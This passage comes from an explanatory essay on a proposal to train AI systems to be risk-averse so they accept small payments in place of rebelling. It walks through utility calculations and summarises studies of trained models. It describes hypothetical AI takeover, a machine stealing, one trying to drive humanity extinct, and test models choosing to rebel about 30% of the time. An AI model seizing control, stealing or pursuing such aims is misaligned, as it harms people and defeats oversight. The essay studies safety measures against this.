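Here *w* is the machine's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α determines how risk-averse it is. In their main example, α is 0.01, so wealth of $100 gives a utility of about 0.63, $500 gives about 0.99, and all the wealth in the universe gives almost exactly 1. The machine has no satiation point, but after the first few hundred dollars, more money adds so little utility that the machine won't risk much to get it.

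Suppose that the machine wants to make paperclips and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels. If it fails, it gets nothing. People offer to pay it *x* dollars to cooperate, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their promise. Rebelling has an expected utility of about 0.5, so it cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5.

That requires about $394. If the machine discounts future pay at 10% a year, a wage of about ten cents a day is worth the same amount. The table compares this machine with a risk-neutral one, whose utility rises in proportion to its resources.

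| Chance that people pay | Offer to the risk-neutral machine | Offer to the risk-averse machine |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56% of the universe | $82 |
| 60% | 83% of the universe | $180 |
| 51% | 98% of the universe | $394 |
| 45% | no offer is enough | no offer is enough |

As the last row shows, the proposal depends more on whether the machine trusts that it will be paid than on how much it is offered. A machine with a 99.9% chance of winning would cooperate only if it were more than 99.9% confident of payment. Thornley and MacAskill accept that they may have nothing to offer an extremely powerful machine. They hope to make deals with weaker machines first, and to pay them to help make later ones safe.

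A preference for a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the universe satisfies the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, even though it seems silly. Nobody can use it to lead the machine through a circle of trades that leaves it with less. The waste argument therefore gives the machine no reason to change, and it would still take the ten cents even if readers who expect machines to become rational are completely right.

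A machine can be made too cautious. Suppose it can also steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394. With α at 0.01, it cooperates. With α above about 0.07, it would steal the $10, because it would prefer a small, nearly certain gain to a roughly even chance of a much larger one.

### Whether training would work

Resources are only means, so a machine's attitude to them ought to depend on its ends. If each unit of metal makes one paperclip, and the machine wants as many paperclips as possible on average, it should be neutral towards risk in metal. Training it to avoid such risks has to change something else about it. It may come to value paperclips differently, have false beliefs about what metal can do, or stop acting on its own values. Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that it would come to value paperclips differently, because false beliefs and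 irrational choices would hurt its performance elsewhere in training.

Researchers can check more easily whether a model trained on small gambles remains cautious about large ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on low-stakes gambles and then tested it on sums up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Training raised the share of cautious, cooperative choices at those higher stakes from about 2% to between 39% and 70%, depending on the method. That is a large change, but even with the most effective method the model still chose to rebel about 30% of the time, which isn't safe.

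In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to give four models a cautious character. They wrote first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained each model to act as if it always had them in front of it. On the standard questions, the two Gemma models learned the character much better than the two Qwen models. But when the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best Qwen versions averaged 90% and 95% correct, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked examples.

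The models failed some of these tests. When the researchers replaced the list of options with a budget to divide freely, models that had learned from examples often put all of it on the gamble. The larger Gemma model was instead too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right amount of caution. All four models also became more inclined to prefer an immediate reward, which nobody had intended. Thornley co-authored both studies, so results from researchers with no stake in the proposal would be useful.

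None of these models had a real chance to seize anything. Forethought acknowledges that developers can't safely train or test a machine on a real opportunity to take over the world. Newer models also come closer to risk neutrality in small gambles over tokens, a trend developers may have to counteract. Their caution about large sums of money is more encouraging.

Even successful training could create new dangers. A machine this averse to risk whose only goal was human welfare might refuse a plan that would almost certainly help people greatly if the plan slightly raised the chance of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule that future out. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this caution with the goal of maximising welfare, and prefer machines that follow instructions within fixed limits.

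A machine running a large company would also have to take risks with money. The proposal is to pay it the way firms pay hedge-fund traders, who may be careful with their own savings but earn bonuses for taking sensible risks with the fund's money. This works only if the machine treats the company's money as someone else's. If it considers everything it controls its own, it will probably be far too timid to run the company.

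The machine's use for resources may also change. A machine that was content with ten cents a day might need much more if a rival threatened to destroy its paperclips. Its designers would then have to hope that it still valued money by the formula rather than by what money could do for it.
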